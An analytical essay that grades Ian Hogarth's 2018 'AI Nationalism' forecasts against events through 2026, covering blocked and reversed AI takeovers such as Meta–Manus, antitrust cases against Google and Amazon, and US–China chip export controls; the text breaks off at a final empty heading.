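# Ian Hogarth's 2018 essay "AI Nationalism" and how its forecasts turned out

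## What the essay argued and what it forecast

In June 2018, the British investor Ian Hogarth posted the essay *AI Nationalism* on his website. It predicted that rapid progress in machine learning would lead states to compete over artificial intelligence and protect their own AI companies, and it popularized the term "AI nationalism" for this kind of geopolitics.

Hogarth studied engineering at Cambridge, where he specialised in machine learning and built a computer vision system to classify images of breast cancer biopsies. In 2007 he co-founded Songkick, a concert listings service, and later invested in start-ups, many of them AI companies. In 2018 he and another investor, Nathan Benaich, began the State of AI Report, an annual survey of the field that closes with predictions for the next twelve months. The British government made him chair of its new AI taskforce in 2023.

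Hogarth had been giving the essay as a talk for nine months before he published it. Recent events had made the subject topical. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the London lab DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Hogarth calls the match a "Sputnik moment" for China. South Korea announced $863 million for AI research, partly in response to the match. In 2017 China's government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. In March 2018 President Trump blocked the $117 billion takeover of the American chip designer Qualcomm by Broadcom, a rival then based in Singapore.

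### From instability to a race

"AI Nationalism" begins with three ways machine learning could upset relations between states. The first is economic. Hogarth expects new businesses to grow very large and millions of jobs to disappear, so the country that invests best may end up the richest. The second is military, through cyberattack, cyberdefence and autonomous weapons. The third, which Hogarth suspects matters most, is scientific. AI that speeds up research in general could give one country a lead in everything else, and his example is a state that is first to build a working fusion reactor.

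Hogarth gives two reasons why this would force governments to act rather than leave the matter to companies. First, nuclear technology and oil both had civilian and military uses, and governments quickly became the main actors in both and remained so. Second, the seven companies he counts as dominating commercial AI (Google, Apple, Amazon, Facebook, Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba) are all American or Chinese. He calls such firms domestic champions, meaning global leaders in AI headquartered in the country concerned. They pay little tax, and even less outside their home markets. A government without a champion therefore faces the job losses without the revenue to compensate the people affected, which is a political problem even if its leaders have no interest in AI.

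Hogarth expects states to move fast once they start. The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, grew from no employees in 1941 to more than 100,000 within three years. If governments took AI as seriously, he writes, investment could reach 10 to 100 times its 2018 level. That would probably speed up the technology and bring forward artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the breadth of human ability, though he concedes that more money does not always produce more progress. He argues that faster progress would cause more instability, which would in turn lead governments to invest more.

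The argument depends heavily on the choice of precedents. The Bennett School's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026), from Cambridge's school of public policy, classes AI with electricity and telecommunications, which drove growth wherever people adopted them, so one country's gain need not be another's loss. Hogarth does say that he uses "arms race" mostly as a figure of speech, for any contest in which an actor's gains depend partly on its lead over the others. But the electricity comparison casts doubt even on this looser claim, because it still assumes that relative position matters.

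### The nine measures

Hogarth then lists what a state can do to advance its interests in AI, roughly in order of how often governments had done each thing over the previous decade:

1. Fund machine learning research and academic institutions.
2. Shape standards and regulations to suit the state's own concerns and companies.
3. Invest indirectly, by subsidising venture capital.
4. Invest directly in key companies.
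5. Become a major customer of domestic champions.
6. Block foreign companies from acquiring domestic AI companies.
7. Block foreign investors from putting money into them.
8. Block partnerships between domestic and foreign companies.
9. Nationalise key domestic AI companies.

Hogarth forecasts "a lot more activity at the bottom of the list" over the next few years. He doesn't say where the bottom begins, but the one example he singles out, governments blocking or even reversing acquisitions of AI start-ups, belongs to the sixth measure, so he seems to mean the last four.

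Some of those four were already in use. Hogarth reported that the United States had blocked Chinese purchases of technology companies in 2016 and 2017, and was considering emergency powers against business partnerships with Chinese firms. France had announced in January 2018 that foreign takeovers of AI companies would need government approval. He cited almost no precedent for nationalisation beyond talk of the Chinese state taking 1% "special management shares" in its technology companies. In his newsletter *Matt's Thoughts In Between* the same week, the investor Matt Clifford agreed that nationalisation might become a key tool, but mildly disagreed about who would use it. Hogarth thought Britain's Labour leaders cared more about railways than about DeepMind, whereas Clifford had heard from people close to them that their interest in radical technology policy was real.

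### The forecasts and how to grade them

The predictions lie scattered through the essay, some in firm language and some as questions. Nine are specific enough to hold against events:

1. **AI policy becomes the single most important area of government policy.** Hogarth states this flatly, without saying how anyone would measure it.
2. **Governments block foreign takeovers of AI companies, and perhaps reverse some.** In the weaker version, political leaders merely "start to question" such deals.
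3. **The United States takes no antitrust action against Google or Amazon.** His reason is that "for now" Washington will care more about its position against China.
4. **Taiwan and the Korean peninsula become more contested between the United States and China,** because the chipmakers that China lacks are there.
5. **Smaller states can afford to compete on compute,** the computing power that trains and runs AI models. The leading companies were spending hundreds of millions of dollars on it, which is little next to a national budget, so "in theory" Germany, Singapore, the UK or Canada could keep up.
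6. **State spending on AI rises steeply.** He calls the spending of 2018 tiny compared with what will come, and asks what would happen if the UK spent something like its £45 billion defence budget instead of roughly £500 million over several years.
7. **Countries without champions become dependent on the United States or China.** He takes this from the investor Kai-Fu Lee, and says that such dependence would amount to a new colonialism.
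8. **Some important research stops appearing in public,** because labs or states fear helping malicious actors. Hogarth calls this the most likely outcome.
9. **A period of AI nationalism comes before any treatment of AI as a global public good.**

Hogarth attaches no probabilities to his forecasts, and the closest he comes to a date is "over the next few years". Almost any forecast of more state involvement comes true eventually, so it is easy to grade him generously. A stricter standard is to count only what had clearly happened by December 2026, and to give less credit for what anyone could have predicted from the trends of 2018. Hogarth deserves little credit for another American veto of a Chinese buyer, because his essay already documents such vetoes. He deserves real credit if a government blocks an American or allied buyer, undoes a completed deal, or takes ownership of an AI company,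 because hardly any government had done these things in 2018.

The eighth forecast also deserves less credit, because OpenAI, then a non-profit lab, had already announced in its charter that it expected to publish less, and Hogarth quotes the passage. His reasons matter as well as his outcomes. If the United States had left Google alone out of inertia, the third forecast would be right but would not support the theory behind it. Some forecasts are also worded so that they can't fail. The ninth has no deadline, so a continuing nationalist period never counts against it. The possible verdicts therefore have to include "too vague to grade" alongside hit, partial and miss.

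### The predictions that had dates

Hogarth was also making stricter predictions at the time. Those in the State of AI Report run for about a year, and the next edition grades them. The State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027*, the running scorecard, has the original wording and verdict for every one since 2018. These are the ones from Hogarth's and Benaich's 2018 to 2022 editions that bear most closely on the essay:

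| Made in | Prediction for the next year | Verdict | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | An OECD government blocks a US or Chinese technology company from acquiring a leading machine learning company worth over $100 million | Miss | Did not happen |
| 2018 | US and Chinese technology companies buy European machine learning companies for over $5 billion in total | Miss | Did not happen |
| 2018 | Access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies becomes an explicit part of the US–China trade war | Miss | Did not happen |
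| 2018 | A major research institution withholds key work because of geopolitical concerns | Hit | Non-disclosure by default at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute; OpenAI's GPT-2 |
| 2020 | Nvidia does not complete its purchase of the British chip designer Arm | Hit | Deadline passed, investigation under way |
| 2021 | A large company buys at least one of five named AI chip start-ups | Miss | No such deal |
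| 2021 | ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, reaches a value of $500 billion | Miss | About $165 billion in October 2022 |
| 2022 | A prominent chip start-up closes, or sells for under half its last valuation | Miss | Lower valuations, but no closure or cheap sale |

Two of these forecasts were right and six were wrong. Four of the eight predictions in the 2018 edition were wrong, and three of those four were about takeovers or chips, which were also subjects of the essay.

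Both predictions scored as correct need some qualification. The 2018 prediction about secrecy specified geopolitical concerns, but OpenAI held back its language model GPT-2 in 2019 for fear of malicious use, which fits the essay's version of the forecast better. Hogarth and Benaich (2021), in *State of AI Report*, scored their Arm prediction a "Yes" while regulators were still investigating and Nvidia's purchase of the company could still have closed. They turned out to be right when Nvidia and Arm's owner, SoftBank, gave up the deal in February 2022 and cited regulatory obstacles, as the State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right* records.

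Hogarth and Benaich defend their misses by arguing that they got the timing wrong more often than the direction. Their best example is the prediction about Taiwanese and South Korean chips, which was a miss in 2019, though by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. The defence has some merit, but State of AI Report also states that "a forecast that cannot be wrong on time is not a forecast", and most of the essay's nine forecasts do not meet that standard. The same page puts the pair's success rate at 38% for geopolitical predictions, with half credit for partial hits, and 75% for predictions about industry. The geopolitical figure is weak evidence because it covers only four predictions, which they graded themselves, but it gives no reason to think they were especially good at predicting when governments would act.

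Hogarth and Benaich were more willing to claim success for the essay, whose forecasts had no dates. By October 2020 the UK and Germany had widened their powers to screen foreign takeovers of AI companies, and Japan had tightened its rules on foreign share purchases in general. *State of AI Report* (Hogarth and Benaich, 2020) cited the essay's prediction that leaders would start to question acquisitions and said that "this is now happening". They had a point about the weak version of the second forecast, although giving ministers the power to block a deal falls well short of blocking one.

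### Arms-race talk and "AI Patriotism"

A different objection concerns the language. In 2021 the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the AI industry, published *How does AI reproduce and reinvent old nationalist projects?*, a short essay by the Cambridge gender studies scholar Kerry McInerney, who then wrote as Kerry Mackereth. She borrows Hogarth's phrase "a new kind of geopolitics" to define AI nationalism, and finds it mainly in talk of an AI arms race between the United States and China that only one side can win. Her main example is the 2021 report in which the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an official panel, told Americans they "must win" the competition.

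McInerney accepts the familiar worry that such talk encourages unsafe development and deepens mutual suspicion, but her own argument is historical. European empires treated machinery as a measure of how civilised a people was and used the ranking to justify colonial rule. AI is also associated with intelligence, another measure that has been used to rank races. In her reading, when the commission calls the contest one of values, it assumes that two civilisations cannot coexist, so that China's existence is itself the threat. She links the resulting fear to the "Yellow Peril", the old Western image of Asian people as a menace, and to the stereotype of Asian workers as machine-like. She does not defend any of the Chinese government's policies, and she presents this racialised form as only one example of AI nationalism.

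McInerney uses Hogarth's essay for a definition and aims her criticism elsewhere. The essay does not present a clash of civilisations. Hogarth has lived in China, admires the country's strategy, and quotes the researcher Jeff Ding on how deeply American and Chinese technology investors depend on each other. McInerney's method can also show that official language echoes older prejudice, but this doesn't establish that prejudice drove the policy. Still, Hogarth writes "arms race" throughout, and such framing has consequences. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how the idea that America must reach AGI before China became a strategy of slowing China down by limiting its supply of chips.

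Hogarth writes that predicting something is different from thinking it good, and he calls nationalism a dangerous path. He cites George Orwell's 1945 distinction between patriotism, which is devotion to a place and a way of life that one has no wish to force on others, and nationalism, which is inseparable from the desire for power. Hogarth recommends "AI Patriotism" for smaller countries in the short term. He argues that the UK should invest in its AI companies and protect them, so that it can look after its own interests and have a credible seat when countries negotiate over AI.

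This avoids some of the criticism. A country can want its own labs without believing that China's gain is its loss, and McInerney's evidence comes from Washington. But Orwell's distinction is between motives, and the nine measures look the same whatever the motive. A foreign government sees only that another government has blocked a takeover, and may well respond in kind. *The Age of AI Nationalism and Its Effects*, the Living Library's summary of a 2024 paper by Susan Aaronson, similarly warns that rules favouring local developers can hold back developers elsewhere and may divide the world into AI haves and have-nots.

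The Bennett School essay suggests that a smaller state can pursue an active industrial policy without joining the AI arms race. It argues that the arms-race metaphor harms every country except the two rivals, because it reduces the others' choices to picking a side. For these countries it recommends public contracts that favour domestic suppliers, firm competition enforcement and support for open-source models. It disagrees with Hogarth about independence. Because about two-thirds of world trade in manufactured goods consists of components, it argues that a British AI industry separate from America and China is not really feasible, and that the sensible aim is to find particular dependencies and reduce them. Hogarth worried in 2018 about countries that were "just a customer state", and that worry has lasted. In October 2026 the British government's own science advisers warned that the country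 risked becoming a "high-value AI customer", according to *Council for Science and Technology urges UK AI sovereignty plan* (Daws, 2026).

Hogarth's argument is weakest where it connects patriotism to the future he wants. He hopes that AI will become a global public good, like GPS or the internet protocols, under a non-profit body that would be a cross between Wikipedia and the United Nations. He believes that stronger small states make this more likely, but he doesn't explain why a country that had built up a valuable AI industry would then share it. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) fills part of the gap by urging Britain to help such countries work together. Hogarth's own two models are not encouraging. One was the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control, and Clifford pointed out within days of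 the essay's publication that the plan had failed. The other was OpenAI, which he praised for being a non-profit but which set up a for-profit arm in 2019.

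## Takeovers of AI companies, blocked and reversed

Hogarth's case for blocking takeovers rests on DeepMind. Google bought the London lab in 2014 for £400 million, after DeepMind had built a program that learned to play Atari games but before AlphaGo made the lab famous. Hogarth asks whether Britain should have blocked the sale, and whether it should buy the lab back and make it independent.

Hogarth thought DeepMind was Britain's best candidate for a domestic champion, with more AI research talent in one place than anywhere else in the world. He thought Google would probably refuse almost any offer for it from a rival, and wondered whether it was by then worth $5 billion, $10 billion or $50 billion. Ideally, he wanted it to become a non-profit international organisation.

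He also gives the best argument against his own position. To follow the same plan independently, DeepMind would have had to raise close to half a billion dollars between 2014 and 2018 with no revenue, when investors rarely put such sums into companies like it. He concludes that its founders probably chose the most ambitious path open to them. If the sale had been vetoed, DeepMind would have needed another source of money, and Hogarth doesn't say who would have supplied it in 2014. His point about funding still holds. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) describes a cash-rich parent as the one thing that OpenAI and Anthropic still lack. Those two labs did raise enormous sums without selling themselves outright, but years later and partly from the same technology giants.

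Hardly anyone in authority considered the question at the time. According to the LessWrong essay *Should we break up Google DeepMind?*, no competition authority reviewed the purchase, because start-ups with high value but little revenue fall below the thresholds for merger review. Parliament discussed it in a general House of Lords debate on research investment several months after the deal closed, according to AI Now Institute's *AI Nationalism(s)* (2024).

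Google's parent company, Alphabet, still owns DeepMind. The lab's managers spent years negotiating for more independence. Their proposals included a partial spin-out and a legal structure used by non-profits, which was close to what Hogarth wanted. Alphabet called off the talks in April 2021, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021). In 2023 Google merged the lab with its other main AI research group, Google Brain. In August 2026 DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive and was replaced as head of the unit by Koray Kavukcuoglu, who works from California.

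The Bloomberg column *London's DeepMind loss leaves a very bitter taste* (ThePrint, 2026) notes that Alphabet's value has risen by about $4 trillion since it bought DeepMind. If DeepMind accounts for only 1% of Alphabet's current value, it is worth roughly $44 billion, near the top of Hogarth's guesses. The column also acknowledges that an independent DeepMind might have struggled to keep its research culture for so long.

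Britain's business secretary, Peter Kyle, shares Hogarth's regret about the sale of British technology companies but prefers a different remedy. In June 2026 he told the BBC that he would have blocked the sale of the chip designer Arm to Japan's SoftBank in 2016. About DeepMind he said only that he "regretted" the sale, because the wealth it created was going elsewhere. He added that he would rather make companies want to stay than use his powers to block sales, according to Jack, in *I'd have vetoed foreign sale of UK tech giant, says Business Secretary*. Hogarth had forecast that political leaders would question the DeepMind acquisition, but Kyle did so twelve years after the sale, too late to affect it.

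### Meta and Manus

China came closest to matching the stronger forecast, that governments would block or even reverse such deals. Manus makes an AI agent, software that carries out tasks such as research or coding with little supervision. Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao founded the company in China, released the product in March 2025 and moved the headquarters and core staff to Singapore that summer. On 29 December 2025 Manus announced that it was joining Meta, the American owner of Facebook. The companies never published a price, but Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta's $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026) put it at around $2 billion, and other press estimates went up to $2.5 billion.

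Meta had promised that no Chinese owners would remain and that Manus would stop operating in China. But on 8 January 2026 China's commerce ministry said it would assess whether the deal complied with Chinese rules on exporting technology, transferring data and investing abroad. In March the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, summoned the two founders to Beijing for questioning. Officials then told them they could not leave the country, according to the Financial Times, as cited in Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). The Wall Street Journal described this as guidance rather than a formal exit ban, and China's foreign ministry said it knew nothing about the matter.

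On 27 April the NDRC published a one-sentence decision that prohibited the foreign acquisition of Manus and required the parties to withdraw from it. The decision gave no reasons and did not name Meta. This was the first time China had used its 2021 foreign investment rules to order a completed deal undone, according to *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026), a briefing by the law firm O'Melveny.

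An American company had bought a Singaporean one, so it isn't obvious why China had a say. The legal analysis Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots* reconstructs the reasoning in roughly these steps:

1. **The work began in China.** Engineers at a Beijing company founded in 2022 built the early version of Manus, and Xiao still held 28% of that company in early 2025.
2. **The NDRC reviewed a "project".** Its decision refers to the acquisition of the Manus project, not to shares in the Singapore company. That wording allowed it to treat the Beijing research, the move abroad and the sale to Meta as one continuous business.
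3. **Chinese law covers indirect investment.** The Foreign Investment Law applies to foreigners who invest in China "directly or indirectly", and the 2021 rules cover deals that give them control of a business in key technologies.
4. **The remedy reaches completed deals.** Once the NDRC prohibits an investment that has already happened, the parties must restore the earlier state of affairs. They cannot appeal.

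The third step uses a broad definition of control, which includes a stake below 50% if it gives the investor material influence over the target's decisions, staff, finances or technology (Zhou 2026, *The Meta-Manus deal*).

How far this stretches the law depends on whether part of the business was still in China, and published accounts disagree about that. Morgan Lewis' *The Manus Decision* (2026) reports that the original Chinese company had been dissolved, in which case China claimed authority over a business largely because of where its technology came from. But TechNode's *China bars foreign investment in Manus AI project* (2026) reports that two affiliated companies in Beijing were still active, which would make the claim more ordinary. Either way, a founder who moves a company abroad can no longer assume that China will treat it as foreign.

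China could have relied on its export controls or competition law instead of its security rules, but O'Melveny argues that export controls give regulators no power to undo a change of ownership, and that a competition case would have been slow and required published reasons. The security rules let the NDRC act quickly and without giving reasons. The NDRC probably also had leverage beyond its legal authority, since both founders were in China when it issued the order.

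Meta insisted that the deal had complied with the law but began to separate the businesses, and by June it had cut Manus off from Meta's data systems. Early investors in Manus, including the Chinese technology group Tencent, were planning to buy it back for about $2 billion, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026). Singapore did not object to China's intervention. In July one of its ministers said that China had broken no local law and that Singapore respected the security concerns of both powers, as Caixin's *Singapore Says China Didn't Violate Local Laws* (2026) reported.

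Manus told its users on 11 August that it would become independent again and would delete some of the data they had generated since the sale. By early September the original founders were running it. In October its parent company raised more than $500 million in a round led by the investment firms Boyu Capital and IDG Capital and joined by Tencent. Manus had been considering a joint venture incorporated in China that could later list in Hong Kong, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026). If that happens, China will have moved the company back to China as well as prevented American ownership of it.

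Hogarth deserves real credit, because a government undid an American buyer's completed purchase of an AI company, which is the strong version of his forecast. The Chambers analysis, written from the perspective of a Chinese disputes lawyer, even describes the order as a form of protection for China's AI industry. Hogarth predicted that motive, though the NDRC has never stated one. But he forecast this for "the next few years", and it took almost eight. His argument was also mainly about countries like Britain defending themselves against American and Chinese giants, whereas the country that acted was China, one of the two that already had champions and the one whose protectionism he had described at length. The Manus order would not have satisfied the dated prediction in the 2018 State of AI Report, which specified a government in the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries that does not include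 China.

The United States had intervened in a completed deal earlier. In August 2020 President Trump ordered the Chinese company ByteDance to give up the American business of its video app TikTok, which had grown out of ByteDance's 2017 purchase of another app, Musical.ly. After a 2024 law and a Supreme Court ruling, a joint venture with majority American ownership took over in January 2026, and ByteDance kept 19.9%. Trump's order came sooner after the essay, but it is weaker evidence for its forecast because the owner was Chinese and TikTok is an AI company only in the sense that much of its value lies in its recommendation algorithm.

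### Britain gets the power to block

In 2018, Britain had little power to stop such a sale. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, which came into force in January 2022, anyone buying more than 25% of a company in one of 17 sensitive sectors had to notify the government first, and a purchase completed without approval was void. AI was one of the 17, but the duty to notify applied only to purchases of companies working on three uses of it: identifying or tracking people, objects or events; advanced robotics; and cybersecurity.

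Ministers can also call in deals outside those sectors, normally for up to five years after completion. They have 30 working days to decide whether a deal needs a full assessment, then another 30 to carry it out, which they can extend by 45. They can then clear the deal, attach conditions, block it or order the buyer to sell. The Act applies to buyers of any nationality.

Britain can now reverse takeovers, but only those completed since 12 November 2020, which excludes the DeepMind deal Hogarth asked about. National security is the only permitted ground, so Kyle's complaint that DeepMind's wealth is going elsewhere would not legally justify blocking a similar sale today.

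Ministers have used the Act mostly against buyers with links to China. In July 2022 they stopped the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Beijing company. That November they ordered Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner, to sell at least 86% of a Welsh chip factory it had bought the year before. The Nexperia order reversed a takeover only four years after the essay, but the factory made chips rather than AI.

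### Nvidia and Arm

The best British candidate for a blocked American takeover is Nvidia's attempt to buy Arm from SoftBank for $40 billion, announced in September 2020. Arm designs the processors inside most smartphones and licenses the designs to companies that compete with one another. The British government intervened on national security grounds in April 2021, under the Enterprise Act 2002. In August the competition regulator reported that Nvidia could use its ownership to restrict rivals' access to Arm's designs. Ministers then ordered a full investigation on both national security and competition grounds.

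The competition argument was much clearer than the security argument. Arm's customers had trusted it because its owner, SoftBank, did not compete with them, whereas Nvidia did. But Arm was already foreign-owned, and Fortune (2021) noted that it was unclear how a change from Japanese to American ownership would affect British security. In December 2021 the Federal Trade Commission, the American competition regulator, sued to stop the deal, and it had no reason to protect British technology from an American company. When Nvidia abandoned the deal in February 2022, no British minister had ruled on the security question.

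The Arm case is therefore weak evidence for AI nationalism and supports Hogarth's forecast only partly at most. The competition objection would have applied equally to a British chipmaker trying to buy Arm, and no government had to decide whether to block an American buyer for being American.

### Five companies that were independent in 2018

Hogarth also named five promising British companies and asked what the government would do if Amazon, Google or Tencent made them a multibillion-dollar offer. His answer was "At present, nothing." He called all five independent start-ups, but this was wrong for Ocado, which had been listed on the London Stock Exchange since 2010.

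| Company | Business in 2018 | Ownership since |
|---|---|---|
| Prowler | Automated decision-making | Became Secondmind in 2020; still privately held in 2024 |
| Graphcore | AI chips | SoftBank bought it in July 2024 |
| Ocado | Warehouse automation | Public shareholders in London |
| Darktrace | Cybersecurity | Thoma Bravo, an American private equity firm, bought it in October 2024 for about $5.3 billion |
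| Benevolent | Drug discovery | Listed in Amsterdam in 2022; merged into a private Luxembourg company in 2025 |

The government blocked none of these deals. The most telling case is Darktrace, an AI cybersecurity company that was sold to an American buyer for billions. Buyers must notify the government of deals in that sector, yet the sale went through. By 2024 Britain had the powers Hogarth wanted but chose not to use them.

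Blocking Graphcore's sale would have kept it British without giving it the capital it needed, which is the other half of the DeepMind problem. Graphcore had raised roughly $700 million to compete with Nvidia, but it failed to win enough customers and reportedly sold for less than it had raised. None of the five companies went to Amazon, Google or Tencent, so the exact situation Hogarth worried about never arose.

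### The antitrust forecast

Hogarth was unusually firm that American antitrust action against Google and Amazon "will not materialise". He thought rivalry with China would come first "for now", and in support he quoted notes Mark Zuckerberg had prepared for a Senate hearing, which warned that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

The Justice Department sued Google in October 2020 over its dominance of internet search. Federal judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly. In September 2025 he barred it from making exclusive distribution deals and ordered it to share some search data with rivals, but he refused to make it sell its Chrome browser. Both sides appealed in early 2026. The department filed a second case against Google in January 2023, over advertising technology. Another judge ruled against Google in April 2025 and heard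 arguments that November on whether to break up the business. The Federal Trade Commission sued Amazon in September 2023, accusing it of illegally protecting its online retail monopoly. In 2024 the court refused to dismiss most of the case, and it has set a trial for February 2027.

The forecast was wrong, and the qualifier "for now" makes it little better, because the Justice Department opened its review of the big technology platforms in July 2019, thirteen months after the essay appeared.

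Hogarth's reasoning does not hold up either. The Trump administration brought the first Google case in the middle of its trade war with China, and the Biden administration brought the Amazon case a year after imposing sweeping controls on chip exports to China. Both administrations treated China as a rival but still sued their own champions. The argument Hogarth expected did appear when Google warned in 2025 that the government's proposals would harm national security, and Google has so far kept Chrome. But Mehta's main reason for leniency was unrelated to China. He found that AI chatbots had begun to give Google real competition in search.

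Hogarth's essay quotes the historian Daniel Yergin on how the US government sometimes championed the big oil companies abroad and at other times attacked them at home as monopolies. Yergin's description fits the government's treatment of Google since 2018 better than Hogarth's forecast does.

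## Export controls and national AI programmes

Hogarth thought semiconductors were arguably the weakest part of China's AI strategy. In 2018 China was importing $260 billion of chips and related products a year, more than it spent on oil, and its chip companies were far smaller than the American, Taiwanese and South Korean leaders. He therefore expected more tension over Taiwan and the Korean peninsula. He did not consider that the United States might refuse to sell China the chips.

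All nine measures are ways for a state to support or restrict its own AI companies. None is an export control, which is a legal limit on supplying technology to foreigners. The closest is the eighth, blocking partnerships between domestic and foreign companies. Yet the United States had already used export controls against Chinese organisations. In 2015 it restricted exports to a Chinese military university because of the university's supercomputers. In April 2018, two months before the essay appeared, it banned American companies from supplying the Chinese telecoms manufacturer ZTE, which had to stop most of its operations within weeks.

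The omission matters because export controls can hurt the same companies that protectionism is meant to help. Blocking a takeover keeps a company at home, while restricting its exports takes away customers in order to hold back a rival. Since 2022, Nvidia, the American company that dominates AI chips, has designed products for China that the US government then restricted.

### From blacklists to a ban on chips

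The first Trump administration mostly targeted individual companies. It put the Chinese technology group Huawei on the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive certain American technology. In 2020 it extended the restrictions to chips made for Huawei anywhere in the world with American tools. But a company can get around a blacklist by reorganising. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes how Huawei sold its phone brand Honor to a Chinese government consortium in November 2020 and reportedly moved some research teams to Honor, which then resumed its partnerships with American suppliers. Officials also granted licences freely, reportedly approving more than $100 billion of exports to Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC in about six months.

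In October 2022 the Biden administration switched to export controls on China as a whole. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security began to require licences for powerful AI chips and for the equipment used to make advanced chips. Japan and the Netherlands, which produce much of that equipment, later agreed to similar limits.

Nvidia responded by designing chips that fell just under the limits. The 2022 rule covered its A100 and H100 chips partly because of how fast they exchanged data with other chips, so Nvidia cut that speed to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. The Chinese lab DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model.

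In October 2023 the bureau closed this gap with a measure called total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's later H200 does about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. The bureau also limited performance relative to a chip's size. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, calculated much more slowly but kept fast memory, which suits running a finished model better than training a new one. In December 2024 the bureau restricted that kind of memory too.

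In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, the US Bureau of Industry and Security issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended licensing requirements for advanced AI chips to the whole world. It exempted 18 partner countries, capped the computing power that most others could import, and by default refused licences for China, Russia and North Korea. It also controlled exports of the weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's output) of the most advanced closed models.

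### The reversals of 2025 and 2026

The second Trump administration has tightened and loosened the controls in turn:

| Date | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Nvidia needs a licence to sell the H20 in China | Tighter |
| May 2025 | The administration announces the end of the AI Diffusion Rule | Looser |
| May 2025 | Makers of chip-design software need licences for Chinese sales | Tighter |
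| July 2025 | The software requirement ends | Looser |
| August 2025 | H20 sales can go ahead if the US government gets 15% of the proceeds | Looser |
| September 2025 | Entity List restrictions extend to majority-owned and half-owned subsidiaries | Tighter |
| November 2025 | The subsidiaries rule stops applying for a year | Looser |
| January 2026 | Officials consider H200 sales to China case by case | Looser |
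| November 2026 | New limits on remote access and on exports to five more countries | Tighter |

Several of these changes came out of bargaining. The administration dropped the software requirement after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare earth magnets, which American manufacturers need. Shortly after Trump met Xi Jinping in South Korea, it suspended the subsidiaries rule until 9 November 2026, according to the Federal Register (2025). In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, its second-best AI chip, in return for paying the government 25% of the proceeds, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). Such payments are legally questionable because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

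The administration still sought to protect American customers' chip supply through its conditions on H200 sales. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the seller must certify that exports will not delay any American order, and that its total shipments of the chip to China and Macau will not exceed half of its shipments to American users. An independent American laboratory must also test the chips.

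The November 2026 rule targets Chinese companies' remote access to restricted chips. Companies that could not import the chips could still rent them over the internet from a data centre in, say, Malaysia. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will supply Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of total processing performance, equivalent to about 760 H200s. They also need one to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the user is an American company that qualifies for an exemption. The law firm Morrison Foerster's briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the rule also formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights.

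The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. They held hands for the cameras but did not resolve their disputes over AI chips and export controls, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

The United States has restricted investment in China as well as chip exports. In 2023 Biden ordered limits on American investment in Chinese companies working on advanced chips and some kinds of AI. The Treasury's rules took effect in January 2025 and, among other things, forbid Americans to fund Chinese AI models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Congress wrote limits on such investment into law in December 2025. These limits are the reverse of Hogarth's seventh measure, which keeps foreign investors out of domestic companies. His essay cited a rise in American-backed deals for Chinese start-ups, from 5 in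 2016 to 20 in 2017, as evidence that investment still connected the two countries.

### China's response

China has restricted exports of gallium, germanium and rare earth magnets, which Western manufacturers need. It has also used competition law. When Nvidia bought the networking company Mellanox in 2020, Chinese regulators approved the deal on condition that Nvidia let Chinese customers buy a year's supply of its chips. In September 2025 they accused Nvidia of breaking those terms, which barred it from refusing sales that American rules prohibited.

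China has turned down chips that the United States was willing to sell. After the United States approved sales of the H20, Chinese officials raised security concerns about it, and they effectively blacklisted another chip that Nvidia had designed for China. A government that keeps out foreign chips slows its own AI companies in the short run to create a market for domestic chipmakers. This is AI nationalism, but it isn't among the nine measures either.

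China's foreign ministry called the November 2026 rule economic coercion (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026).

Hogarth's forecast about Taiwan and Korea has mostly come true for their chip companies. In 2024, American officials ordered Taiwan's TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, to stop shipping certain AI chips to China after Huawei had obtained TSMC-made chips through other design companies. In September 2025, American officials ended the blanket permission that let Samsung and SK Hynix, South Korea's two big memory makers, bring American equipment into their Chinese factories. It is harder to say how much chips have worsened the older dispute over Taiwan.

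### Did the controls work?

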